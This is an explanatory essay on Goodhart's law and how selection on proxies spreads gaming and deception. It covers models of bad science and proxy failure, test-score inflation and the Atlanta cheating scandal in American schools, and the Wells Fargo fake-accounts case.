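The two parts of the score, quality and gaming, are independent, and each follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and gaming one of 5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent parts add up, so the variance of the score is 100 + 25, or 125. On average, each part's share of a person's distance from the mean equals its share of the variance, so quality accounts for 100/125, or 80 per cent. If someone scores 20 points above average, 16 of those points come from quality and 4 from gaming, on average. If gaming varied as much as quality, the split would be 10 and 10.

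If the firm promotes the top tenth, the promoted employees score about 19.6 points above average, with 15.7 points coming from higher quality and 3.9 from more gaming. If recruits then copy both their quality and their gaming exactly, average gaming rises by 3.9 points in one round, as the covariance term in the Price equation predicts. No one has to change their own behaviour or know that the firm rewards gaming.

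In this example, selection still does more good than harm, since quality rises four times as much as gaming. But selection can make the work worse if gaming takes time away from quality. Suppose quality now has a standard deviation of 5 and gaming one of 10, with a correlation of −0.8 between them, so that people who game more tend to do worse work. Someone who scores 20 points above average is, on average, about 27 points above average in gaming and 7 points below in quality.

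Luck would affect a single round of promotions just as gaming does. If the second part of the score were luck, 4 of the top scorers' 20 points would still come from it. But luck does not carry over to the next year, and recruits cannot learn it from colleagues. A habit of gaming can persist and spread because it raises scores. If it raises them because managers mistake it for quality, it is functional deception.

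### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The score example illustrates only one way in which a proxy and a goal can come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever else affects the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
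- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to wind damage.
- Causal: acting on the proxy changes what connected it to the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

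Only the adversarial kind requires other people with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable, because no measure is exact.

The harm from selecting people by score depends on how common very large errors are. In the first score example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 among all employees but only about 0.53 among the top 1 per cent. Even in that group, a higher score indicates higher quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when the goal and the errors both follow normal distributions, the correlation approaches zero only very slowly as selection gets stricter.

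The result is different when the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. This could happen if most employees exaggerate slightly and a few fabricate everything, in which case the highest scores would belong mostly to those few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that in such cases the correlation between score and quality can become negative among top scorers, so that a higher score there is a sign of lower quality. Their analysis suggests that even if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive.

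### Selection of the luckiest

If the proxy depends partly on luck, strict selection can also slow improvement over many generations. In *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2025) studied a model in which each individual has an inherited value (its genotype) and a visible value (its phenotype), which is the genotype plus random noise. In each generation, N young are born and the K with the highest phenotypes reproduce. Their offspring inherit the genotype, with small random mutations, but not the noise.

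Breeding from fewer individuals makes a population improve faster, up to a point. Beyond that point, breeding from even fewer slows improvement, because an individual needs exceptional luck to be selected. The few young with the very best genotypes mostly have ordinary luck, so they don't reproduce and their genotypes are lost.

The best number of individuals to breed from depends on how much the noise varies compared with the mutations. In the limit of a very large population, if the noise varies three times as much, the best number is the square root of the population size, or about 316 out of 100,000. If it varies twice as much, the best number is the cube root, or about 46. If it varies less than the mutations, it is best to breed from just a handful. These figures are only rough for real populations, because even large simulated populations differ considerably from the limit.

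Talyigás and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law in evolution. It involves no deception, since no individual does anything to raise its phenotype and the noise is not inherited. A Goodhart failure therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone gamed the measure. The evidence so far comes from mathematics and simulation. The researchers suggest testing the effect on microbes by having them swim through a tube, letting only the fastest reproduce, and varying the fraction selected.

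### The natural selection of bad science

Scientists need publications to get jobs, which makes science a good setting for studying how institutions select people by a number. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that selecting scientists this way can spread poor methods even if every scientist is honest. Research methods are subject to selection because they vary, some lead to more publications than others, and students learn them from their supervisors.

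To check the argument, they built a model of 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each lab tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A lab's power, W, is its chance of detecting an effect that is real. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents all the care it takes to avoid false alarms. The chance that it finds support for a false hypothesis is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of starting a new investigation at each time step is

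h = 1 − 0.2 log10 e

More careful labs therefore make fewer mistakes but get less done. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table shows what these rules imply for labs with a power of 0.8 that do no replications.

| Effort | Investigations in 100 steps | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
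| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

At the end of each step, the model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most publication credit founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's methods with occasional small changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model for a million steps, 50 times for each set of conditions.

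"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" simulates labs whose effort stays constant while their power evolves. Power and the false-positive rate both rise to 100 per cent, so the labs find support for every hypothesis they test. The paper calls this unrealistic because no real lab could get away with it. A more plausible version assumes that institutions can keep power at 0.8, and lets effort evolve from a starting value of 75. Effort then falls, and false findings become more common.

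They also tested whether replication, in which labs repeat published studies, would stop the decline in effort. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained from publishing. Effort fell more slowly, but it still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

A simpler simulation without evolution suggested why. With enough replication, careful labs earned more credit on average than careless ones. But the labs with the most credit were careless ones that were lucky enough not to have their mistakes exposed. In the simulation with evolution, the most successful lab in each group of ten founded the new lab, so the lucky few mattered more than the average.

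Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report an independent check of the model, which the programmer rebuilt from its written description before looking at the original code. The main results held, but the comparison revealed a coding error that affected one experiment, in which labs could evolve to do more or fewer replications. With the error fixed, replications at first came to make up almost all of the labs' work, peaking after about 730,000 steps, because they were easy to publish and could be done carelessly. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless work on new hypotheses became more advantageous and replication declined. The false-positive rate still rose to 67 per cent, the value the formula gives at the lowest possible effort. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledge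 the error, which left their conclusions unchanged.

Whether the careless methods are functional deception depends on why they spread. A lab with the lowest effort publishes 68 findings in 100 steps, compared with 7.8 for a lab with an effort of 75. If journals could recognise and reject every false finding, the low-effort lab would still publish more, 8 compared with 5, because it works faster. Most of its advantage therefore comes from journals and readers being unable to tell false findings from true ones, even though the lab reports its findings honestly.

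The model may exaggerate how well careless labs do. The careless lab makes more true discoveries than the careful one because Smaldino and McElreath let effort fall without any loss of statistical power. In real research, hurried studies with few participants often miss effects that exist, although those lost discoveries would matter little to a lab that publishes mostly false ones.

The evidence from real science is less conclusive. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering work published from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. Competition for jobs seems to have increased. New recruits in evolutionary biology at the CNRS, France's national research organisation,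 had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

Selection would explain why decades of advice had so little effect. But researchers may also have deliberately run small studies to save time and money, or run them because they misunderstood statistics. Smaldino and McElreath think that all of these probably contributed, and that the available evidence can't show how much each did. They also did not run a full sensitivity analysis, which would show how much their results depend on the numbers they chose.

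The decline in their model depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that careers depend on the number of publications, whereas many hiring committees also try to judge quality. The other is that negative results go unpublished. Smaldino and two colleagues reconsidered the second assumption in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), noting that more journals now accept studies based on their plans, before the results are known. Papers published this way report negative results much more often. If negative results also bring as much prestige as positive ones, a lab gains less from false positives. Selection under different rules about what to publish and reward therefore need not produce the decline.

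### Whether proxy failure has a single mechanism

John and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and many misleading signals in nature share a mechanism. In their terms, a regulator is whatever rewards or selects others in pursuit of a goal, and agents are whatever it rewards or selects. A government can be a regulator, and so can a peahen choosing a mate. They argue that whenever a regulator relies on an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. They call the resulting divergence proxy failure.

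They say this pressure requires that the proxy have consequences for the agents and that some ways of raising it serve the goal better than others. Regulators can rarely avoid proxies, because they can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence of what they reward, and have to rank their options somehow.

One of the biological examples John and colleagues give is the race among newborn marsupials for their mother's teats. Some mothers bear more young than they have teats. In 1920 a researcher described 18 newborn opossums that reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. The mother in effect selects her young by speed. Newborns have unusually strong forelimbs, and John and colleagues argue that a weak newborn that puts its growth into its forelimbs can beat a healthier one that develops evenly.

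The pressure does not always lead to failure. John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator limits it. A firm that rewards useless work may go bankrupt, and a female that falls for misleading signals may leave fewer surviving young. The same process keeps mimics from fooling predators too often. A public body can keep using a bad measure for much longer because it has no competitors to replace it.

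In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, one of the commentaries published with the article, Pernu (2024) objects that the theory is not fully general. He proposes that proxy failure is a feature of all adaptive control systems, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one views the system. The Hanoi bounty, for example, failed the authorities but worked well for the rat breeders. Judging whether a proxy has failed is harder in nature, because a peahen has no stated goal and biologists have to attribute one to her.

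John and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say a proxy fails only relative to a particular regulator's goal, and that attributing goals to animals is a convenient way to describe what selection has produced. They also discuss artificial sweeteners, which trigger taste receptors that evolved to detect sugar. The receptors fail as sugar detectors, but people who want sweetness without calories welcome this.

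Critics have also questioned whether some of the biological examples are failures at all. A peahen that prefers long tails will tend to have long-tailed sons, which other peahens will also prefer, so her choice may bring her more grandchildren even if a long tail is no sign of health. Likewise, winning the race to a teat may be a reasonable test of a newborn's vigour. Another difficulty is that people's rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't break down with use. This may be because nothing gains by exploiting them, just as the simulated robots gained nothing by misleading colony-mates that shared their genes.

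In all the cases, as the theory holds, whatever raises the proxy most easily tends to become more common. But the theory treats deliberate responses and selection as versions of one process, although only deliberate responses involve intent. Hanoi's rat breeders, for example, understood the bounty, while a newborn opossum understands nothing about the race. John and colleagues also expect proxies to fail more badly in more complex systems, where there are more ways to raise a proxy without serving the goal, but they acknowledge that no one has rigorously tested this.

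## Does teaching to the test mislead without anyone lying?

Schools are a good place to study how a measure becomes misleading when people are rewarded for raising it, because researchers can check the scores by giving the same pupils a different test. Since the 1980s, many American states and school districts have used test scores to reward or punish pupils, teachers and principals. Scores often rise in the first few years. Some of the rise may be learning, and some may be score inflation, which is any rise in scores beyond the rise in pupils' knowledge of the subject.

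### Why scores can rise faster than knowledge

A test covers only a small part of a subject. People who read the results treat that part as a sample, much as a pollster questions 1,000 voters to learn about millions. The poll would be misleading if a candidate learned which 1,000 people the pollster would call and campaigned only among them. Teachers often have similar advance knowledge, because last year's test is a good guide to this year's.

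Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 small skills and the test always draws on the same 100. A pupil starts the year knowing half of the tested skills and half of the rest, and learns 100 more. If the teacher covers the subject evenly, about 10 of the new skills will be on the test, and the pupil's knowledge and score both rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If the teacher favours the test's topics, so that 40 of the new skills are on it, the score rises to 90 per cent, but the pupil still knows 60 per cent of the subject. The pupil hasn't cheated, and the teacher has told nobody anything false.

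### Five ways to raise a score

| Practice | What happens to pupils' knowledge | What a reader of the scores may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more or better | It grows | Nothing |
| Narrowing the syllabus | It grows in tested topics and may shrink in others | The whole subject has improved |
| Drilling the test's style of question | It grows little | Pupils could answer the same questions in another form |
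| Choosing which pupils to test or help | It grows for some pupils | Pupils in general have improved |
| Changing answers | Nothing | The pupils gave those answers |

A teacher can want to raise scores without wanting to mislead anyone. A teacher who drills multiple-choice questions may think the test covers what matters most, or may only be doing what the principal asked. Someone who changes pupils' answers is clearly deceiving on purpose, since the scheme depends on others believing the answers are the pupils' own. Excluding pupils from a test may or may not be meant to mislead. A teacher may place a struggling child in special education because the child needs help, or because the child's score will then not count.

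### A second test for the same pupils

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. It tested children in the seventh month of third grade and reported their scores as grade equivalents, so the national average for these children was 3.7.

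In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in maths on the old test. The median fell to 3.7 on the new test, but by 1990 it had climbed to 4.3, well above average. That year Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored about 3.8, four months below the 1986 median on the same test. On more recent national norms the figure was 3.7, exactly average and six months below the district's result on the new test.

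The fall since 1986 does not prove that pupils knew less maths than before. Teachers had probably prepared pupils for the old test while it counted, so the 1986 score may have been inflated too. But the six-month gap between scores on two similar tests in the same year is hard to explain if both tests measured general skill in maths.

To check whether pupils made less effort on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind. This form didn't count either, yet the median scores came within a month of the official ones. Fraud is also an unlikely explanation, because scores on the parallel form should have dropped if teachers had altered answer sheets or taught the exact questions in advance, although a few weeks' extra practice could have hidden a small drop.

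The researchers also wrote a test with the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because open-ended questions are harder, they first calibrated the test in two other districts. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in maths and 7 points lower in reading than on the official test. The reading results were less consistent overall. When pupils took both commercial tests in 1990, the median reading scores hardly differed.

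In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps, a critic of this research, calls the evidence that coaching inflates scores "less than abundant" and points out that neither the district nor its tests have been identified. The complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study in the same schools. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts considered the study politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before its pupils were due to be tested. Later studies in Texas and Chicago used named tests.

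### Rising scores in Texas

Texas fully introduced its state test in 1994, and the score gains that followed became known as the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The national assessment is harder to coach for because each pupil answers only a sample of its questions, and nobody in the school gains from a high score.

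They measured gains in standard deviations, which makes different tests comparable. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on the national assessment rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much as they did across the country. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between white and black pupils grew slightly on the national assessment but shrank on the state test, where it ended up about half as large. Meanwhile, a state official was telling the press that Texas had been closing the gap.

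Klein and colleagues did not establish why the results differed. They thought narrow test preparation was a plausible reason, because the state published its questions every year and the next year's looked much the same. The state test was also too easy for some pupils, which may have made the gap between groups look smaller. But an easy test would have held down the overall gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

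Klein and colleagues also studied 20 schools where about 2,000 fifth-graders took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three others. Pupils' scores on the state maths test and an open-ended maths test had a correlation of 0.46. School averages usually agree more closely than individual scores, but here their correlation was 0.02, so a school's average on the state maths test was no guide to its average on the other maths test. School averages on the three other tests agreed well with one another, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. The researchers were reluctant to generalise because the schools were all in one part of the state and were not a representative sample.

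The report came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes its apparent conflict with an earlier study, also from RAND, that had praised Texas's results on the national assessment. But the earlier study compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared Texas's gains on two tests. A state can do well for its population and still have inflated scores on its own test.

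### What changed in Chicago

In Texas, researchers could see that two tests gave conflicting results but not which skills had improved. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) used more detailed records from Chicago. From 1996–97 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and staff at a school that failed to improve could lose their jobs. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grades had to pass the city's reading and maths tests to move up a grade.

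By 2000, maths scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds, and reading scores were about 0.20 higher. Similar cities without such a policy had no comparable rise. But Chicago's pupils also took a state test with lower stakes, and their scores on it did not jump when the policy began.

The city had used the same version of its test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. Basic skills made up a large part of the city's test and are easier to drill.

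Reading scores rose about equally on all types of question. After allowing for difficulty, they rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth, apparently because pupils were concentrating for longer. A parent who took the higher score as proof of better reading would have been partly wrong. But the new score may have been more accurate, if pupils had previously given up before showing what they could do.

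Schools also changed whom they tested and what they taught. More pupils went into special education, where their scores often did not count, and more had to repeat a year before reaching the grades in which they had to pass. Gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which the policy did not cover. But science and social studies scores still improved, and scores on the state test kept rising as they had before, so there is little sign that pupils ended up knowing less.

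### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass rate changes only when someone crosses the pass mark. Suppose 10 pupils in a year group of 100 are just below it, and extra lessons raise each of their scores by two points, enough to pass. The pass rate goes up by 10 percentage points, while the average score goes up by 0.2 points. The 10 pupils have learned something, but a parent of one of the other 90 may believe the whole school has improved.

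In a 2010 study, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found signs of this in Chicago. They looked at two reforms, the city's own in 1996 and a federal one in 2002, and compared pupils tested after each reform with similar pupils tested before it. Scores rose in the middle of the range but not among the weakest pupils, who had little chance of passing. Jacob's results fit this pattern. Pupils who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles nationally gained more than classmates above or below that range.

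Teachers can give more time to pupils near the pass mark without wanting to mislead anyone. They may think these pupils will benefit most, and passing matters a great deal to a child who would otherwise repeat a year.

### Detecting altered answers

Forgery leaves different traces from coaching. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched for them in the answers that Chicago pupils in grades three to eight gave between 1993 and 2000. One sign is a class whose scores leap and then stall, because pupils can't carry forward knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

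score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class with ordinary gains, ranked 0.5 in both years, scores 0.5. A talented teacher's class might rank 0.95 the first year and 0.5 the next, which gives 1.15. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.1 scores 1.71.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers unlikely to occur by chance. They also looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In honest classes, volatile scores and odd answer patterns are largely unrelated, so finding both is strong evidence of cheating.

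They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. The city then let them retest some classes under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other classes kept their gains. Coaching would not explain this, because coached pupils can usually repeat their results on a similar test. Cheating had also increased after the 1996 policy, but only in low-achieving classes, where the pressure was greatest. Jacob reports that this increase could account for only an extremely small part of the city's rise in scores.

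### Fraud in Atlanta

*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, the June 2011 report by the Governor's Special Investigators, describes cheating on a much larger scale. The investigators examined 56 schools and found cheating on the 2009 state test in 44 of them. They identified 178 educators as involved, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed.

The investigators started with a count of erased answers that had been changed from wrong to right. They flagged a class if its count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. More than a fifth of classes were flagged in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 elsewhere in Georgia. Erasures alone can't show who made them, but the confessions removed much of the doubt.

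At Parks Middle School, the share of eighth-graders meeting the maths standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent in a single year. One teacher there admitted opening the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copying them and melting the plastic closed again with a lighter. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so before altering the tests the teacher photographed the coordinator's office to be able to put everything back in place. Once, the principal took the coordinator out to lunch while others changed answers. This was intentional deception, because they planned around what another person would notice and conclude.

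*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) identifies pressure to meet targets as the main cause of the cheating. But the district also kept and rewarded people who cheated. Its superintendent publicly praised the principal of Parks, and the first person to report cheating to the investigators had already told his superiors, who reprimanded him. Selection can therefore help spread even planned fraud. The selection in Atlanta wasn't blind, though, since the investigators concluded that senior officials knew or should have known about the cheating.

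After press coverage and visits by state monitors, the share of classes flagged for suspected fraud at Parks fell from 89.5 per cent in 2009 to 4 per cent in 2010. Monitors would have had much less effect on coaching, which teachers can do openly.

### Evidence of real learning

Holding schools accountable for test scores can also give pupils knowledge that carries over to other tests. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to test pupils and judge schools by the results. In a 2011 study, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had such systems with states where the law changed more. They used scores from the national assessment, so coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain the gains they found.

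By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. There was some improvement in eighth-grade maths, mostly among low achievers, and none in fourth-grade reading. Texas had also improved substantially in fourth-grade maths on the national assessment, more than the country as a whole, although its gain on the state test was larger still. Real learning and inflation can therefore occur together, and the official score alone isn't enough to tell how much of a rise is due to each.

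### Whether score inflation is deception

Inflated scores mainly mislead people outside the classroom. Parents and voters want to know whether children can do maths, and Koretz and colleagues doubted that many cared about maths as one particular test measures it. Teachers can also be misled if they inherit a class that someone else has coached. In Atlanta, false scores also hurt pupils, because those who appeared to be doing well did not get remedial lessons.

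Ordinary measurement error doesn't explain the pattern, because the effects of lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep on individual pupils' scores mostly cancel out across a district. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, five of the 36 schools did at least a year worse in maths on the old test than on the current one. Only five did better on the old test, none by more than about three months.

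Coaching is functional deception only if it persists because people mistake the scores for wider knowledge, so an error that usually goes one way isn't enough to establish it. One way to find out would be to publish results from an unfamiliar test alongside the official ones. If officials then stopped rewarding coached schools, and coaching declined, their mistake had been helping to sustain it. But coaching might continue because the rules reward the official score whatever it means, or because officials want the skills on that test. Klein and colleagues recommended periodic "audit" tests to check whether gains were real, and these could also help answer this question.

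In Texas, at least, people across the country admired the system because they took its scores for learning, and that mistake probably helped to sustain it. It is less clear that coaching spread by selection. Chicago's scores rose within a few years, most of all in the schools under threat, and by 2002 the city had only recently closed any elementary schools. That is too little turnover for the rise to have come mainly from replacing teachers who didn't coach. Teachers and pupils were responding to incentives, so Chicago shows how scores can mislead without anyone lying, but it is weak evidence that selection alone can make scores misleading.

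## How much of the deception under sales targets was deliberate?

Chicago's schools replaced few teachers while their scores were rising, so selection had little time to work. It had more opportunity at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. Between 2011 and 2015, the bank's retail division lost 30 to 41 per cent of its staff each year, and it ranked and promoted people by their sales. Employees opened perhaps two million accounts and credit cards without customers' permission, and later investigations recorded in detail who knew about it.

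### Targets and rankings

From 1998 the bank relied increasingly on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It told investors how many products the average household held and presented growth in this number as proof of success.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how the sales targets worked in the branches. Staff called the yearly targets "50/50 plans" because the division's leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly reports ranked regions and districts by sales, and scorecards showed employees how far they were from their targets. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who made 13 could earn $800. In Los Angeles, branch managers had to run between two lines of costumed colleagues and report their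 sales at a whiteboard.

Each target was also based on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch's customers want 900 new accounts a year, and the staff open 1,000, of which 100 are unwanted. If the target then rises by 10 per cent a year and demand stays the same, the staff need 200 unwanted accounts in the second year and 310 in the third. Regional managers warned the division's leaders about this. The bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020 that its leaders had rarely allowed for false sales when setting new targets.

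### What employees did

Some employees forged customers' signatures to open accounts, or ordered debit cards and made up the PINs that activated them. Others talked customers into accounts they knew the customers would never use, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

An account with no money in it is probably unwanted, so the bank tracked how many new accounts received a deposit and later required one before crediting the sale. Some employees then moved money into the new account from another of the customer's accounts, often without permission. The bank also surveyed customers by telephone, and some employees entered false phone numbers so that it couldn't reach them. Unlike Ofria's digital organisms, which also got around a test, these employees understood what the bank's checks were for.

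The bank analysed accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 and found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised, according to an order from the CFPB (2016), the federal consumer finance regulator. About 85,000 of them incurred roughly $2 million in fees. Mortgage Daily reports a further 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised.

These figures count suspicious accounts rather than proven forgeries. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the method behind them, and American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* concludes that the true scale will probably never be known. The number of dismissals is more certain. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches.

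### How the case ended

In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB (2016), $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, and $50 million to Los Angeles. The next month it abolished sales targets in its branches, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls. Under the 2020 settlement it paid another $3 billion, and prosecutors agreed not to bring criminal charges if it kept to the terms.

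Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division from 2007 to 2016, was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reports that she received three years' probation, including six months of home confinement. Stumpf paid the OCC a $17.5 million penalty. The last case, against the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, ended in October 2025 when the OCC dropped a $10 million fine and a ban from the industry, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025).

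The Federal Reserve lifted its limit on the bank's growth in June 2025 and terminated the rest of its order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that no public consent orders remained, but National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reported that one public enforcement action of some kind did.

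### Who knew and what they intended

The people who opened false accounts knew what they were doing. The directors' law firm reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had lost their jobs or resigned over such conduct, and most of these employees had admitted it. They usually blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. The files were not a random sample, and people in trouble have a reason to blame their bosses. But falsifying a customer's phone number makes little sense unless you expect the customer to say something unwelcome. This deception is fully intentional because it depends on what someone else knows and might find out.

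Junior staff often said that branch managers had told them to break the rules. Branch managers said that their own superiors demanded sales, but rarely claimed to have received explicit orders. Only nine of the 1,341 files contain an employee's accusation that a district manager, one level above the branch, directed misconduct.

Regional managers responded differently to the targets. Pam Conboy, who ran Arizona, told a district manager to keep the share of new accounts that were funded above the bank's minimum of 87.5 per cent, and warned that aiming for 100 per cent would reduce sales. She was therefore willing to let up to one in eight new accounts stay empty. That is far from ordering forgeries, but it meant that many forged accounts could stay empty without breaching the minimum. On the West Coast, Lisa Stevens repeatedly told the division's leaders that the targets were too high.

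Those leaders had known of the problem for years. In 2004 an internal investigator projected 680 cases of gaming for the year, up from 63 in 2000, and wrote that employees felt they could not meet their targets without it. There is no evidence that this document reached Tolstedt, but she knew of the misconduct by then and learned over time that it was linked to the targets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*. She also wrote to Stumpf in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

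In 2015 Tolstedt helped prepare a memorandum for a committee of the bank's board, knowing it would also go to the OCC. The memorandum left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct and how few suspicious cases her division examined. As of July 2014, the division's monitoring led to an investigation of at most one in 2,000 of the employees whose activity had raised a red flag.

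The Wells Fargo directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson held back information so they could deal with the problem on their own terms, not because they wanted to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so this is a guess about her motives. The directors also had an interest in blaming the division, although they criticised the board as well.

Stumpf learned in 2013 that about 1 per cent of the division's staff lost their jobs each year over sales misconduct. He took this to mean that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. In 2015 he wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic". Board members first learned the total number of dismissals from the September 2016 settlements.

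Branch employees meant to deceive customers and the bank, and at least one senior executive meant to hide the scale of the deception from a regulator. But there is no sign that anyone planned for thousands of branches to open false accounts. The Department of Justice found that the division's leaders regarded poor-quality sales as a necessary by-product of growth. They foresaw and accepted this side effect without intending it, which may be just as blameworthy.

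### How much came from selection

Thousands of people under the same pressure can come up with the same trick independently, so a pattern that nobody planned is not necessarily the result of selection. Selection occurs only if employees who game their numbers stay longer or rise further than others, or if colleagues copy them more.

With turnover as high as Wells Fargo's, small differences in who left could have greatly changed the share of employees who gamed their sales. Suppose 10 per cent of employees game their sales, and 20 per cent of them leave each year, including those who get caught, while 37 per cent of everyone else leaves. Total turnover is then about 35 per cent. If recruits pick up the habits of those who stay, the share who game rises to 12 per cent after one year and 27 per cent after five, even if no employee changes their behaviour.

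It is not known whether departures followed this pattern. Witnesses told the directors that some people lost their jobs for missing targets, but the investigation did not establish how many. The bank also dismissed people for gaming, which worked against the pattern. High turnover was also common at other financial firms, which lost 28 per cent of their tellers in 2010, while the division lost 33 per cent.

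The evidence about promotion is better. Witnesses consistently said that promotion at every level regularly depended on sales, and the Department of Justice found that Tolstedt promoted managers who tolerated misconduct and held them up as models. Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. Other regional leaders went to study her methods, and she travelled to teach them. Arizona also had one of the highest rates of suspected false deposits per employee. However, the only methods she is known to have taught were morning meetings and frequent calls to branches, and witnesses said that many regions didn't copy her.

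Bad practices also spread when employees moved between branches. One branch manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as "coming with" an account, as if the customer had no choice. A recruit who heard this from a trusted manager might have repeated it in good faith. The practice would then have been functional deception without intent, persisting because it misled customers.

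The career of another manager, Shelley Freeman, fits the same pattern. She ran the Los Angeles region, known for its sales pressure, until 2009. Until she left, the share of new accounts with a deposit was consistently lower there than in the division as a whole, and afterwards it was consistently higher. Freeman moved to Florida, where the share had fallen to about 71 per cent by September 2012, compared with 77 per cent for the division. This suggests that a manager could bring a way of selling from one region to another. But many of the Florida branches had recently joined the bank in a merger, so her arrival was not the only change.

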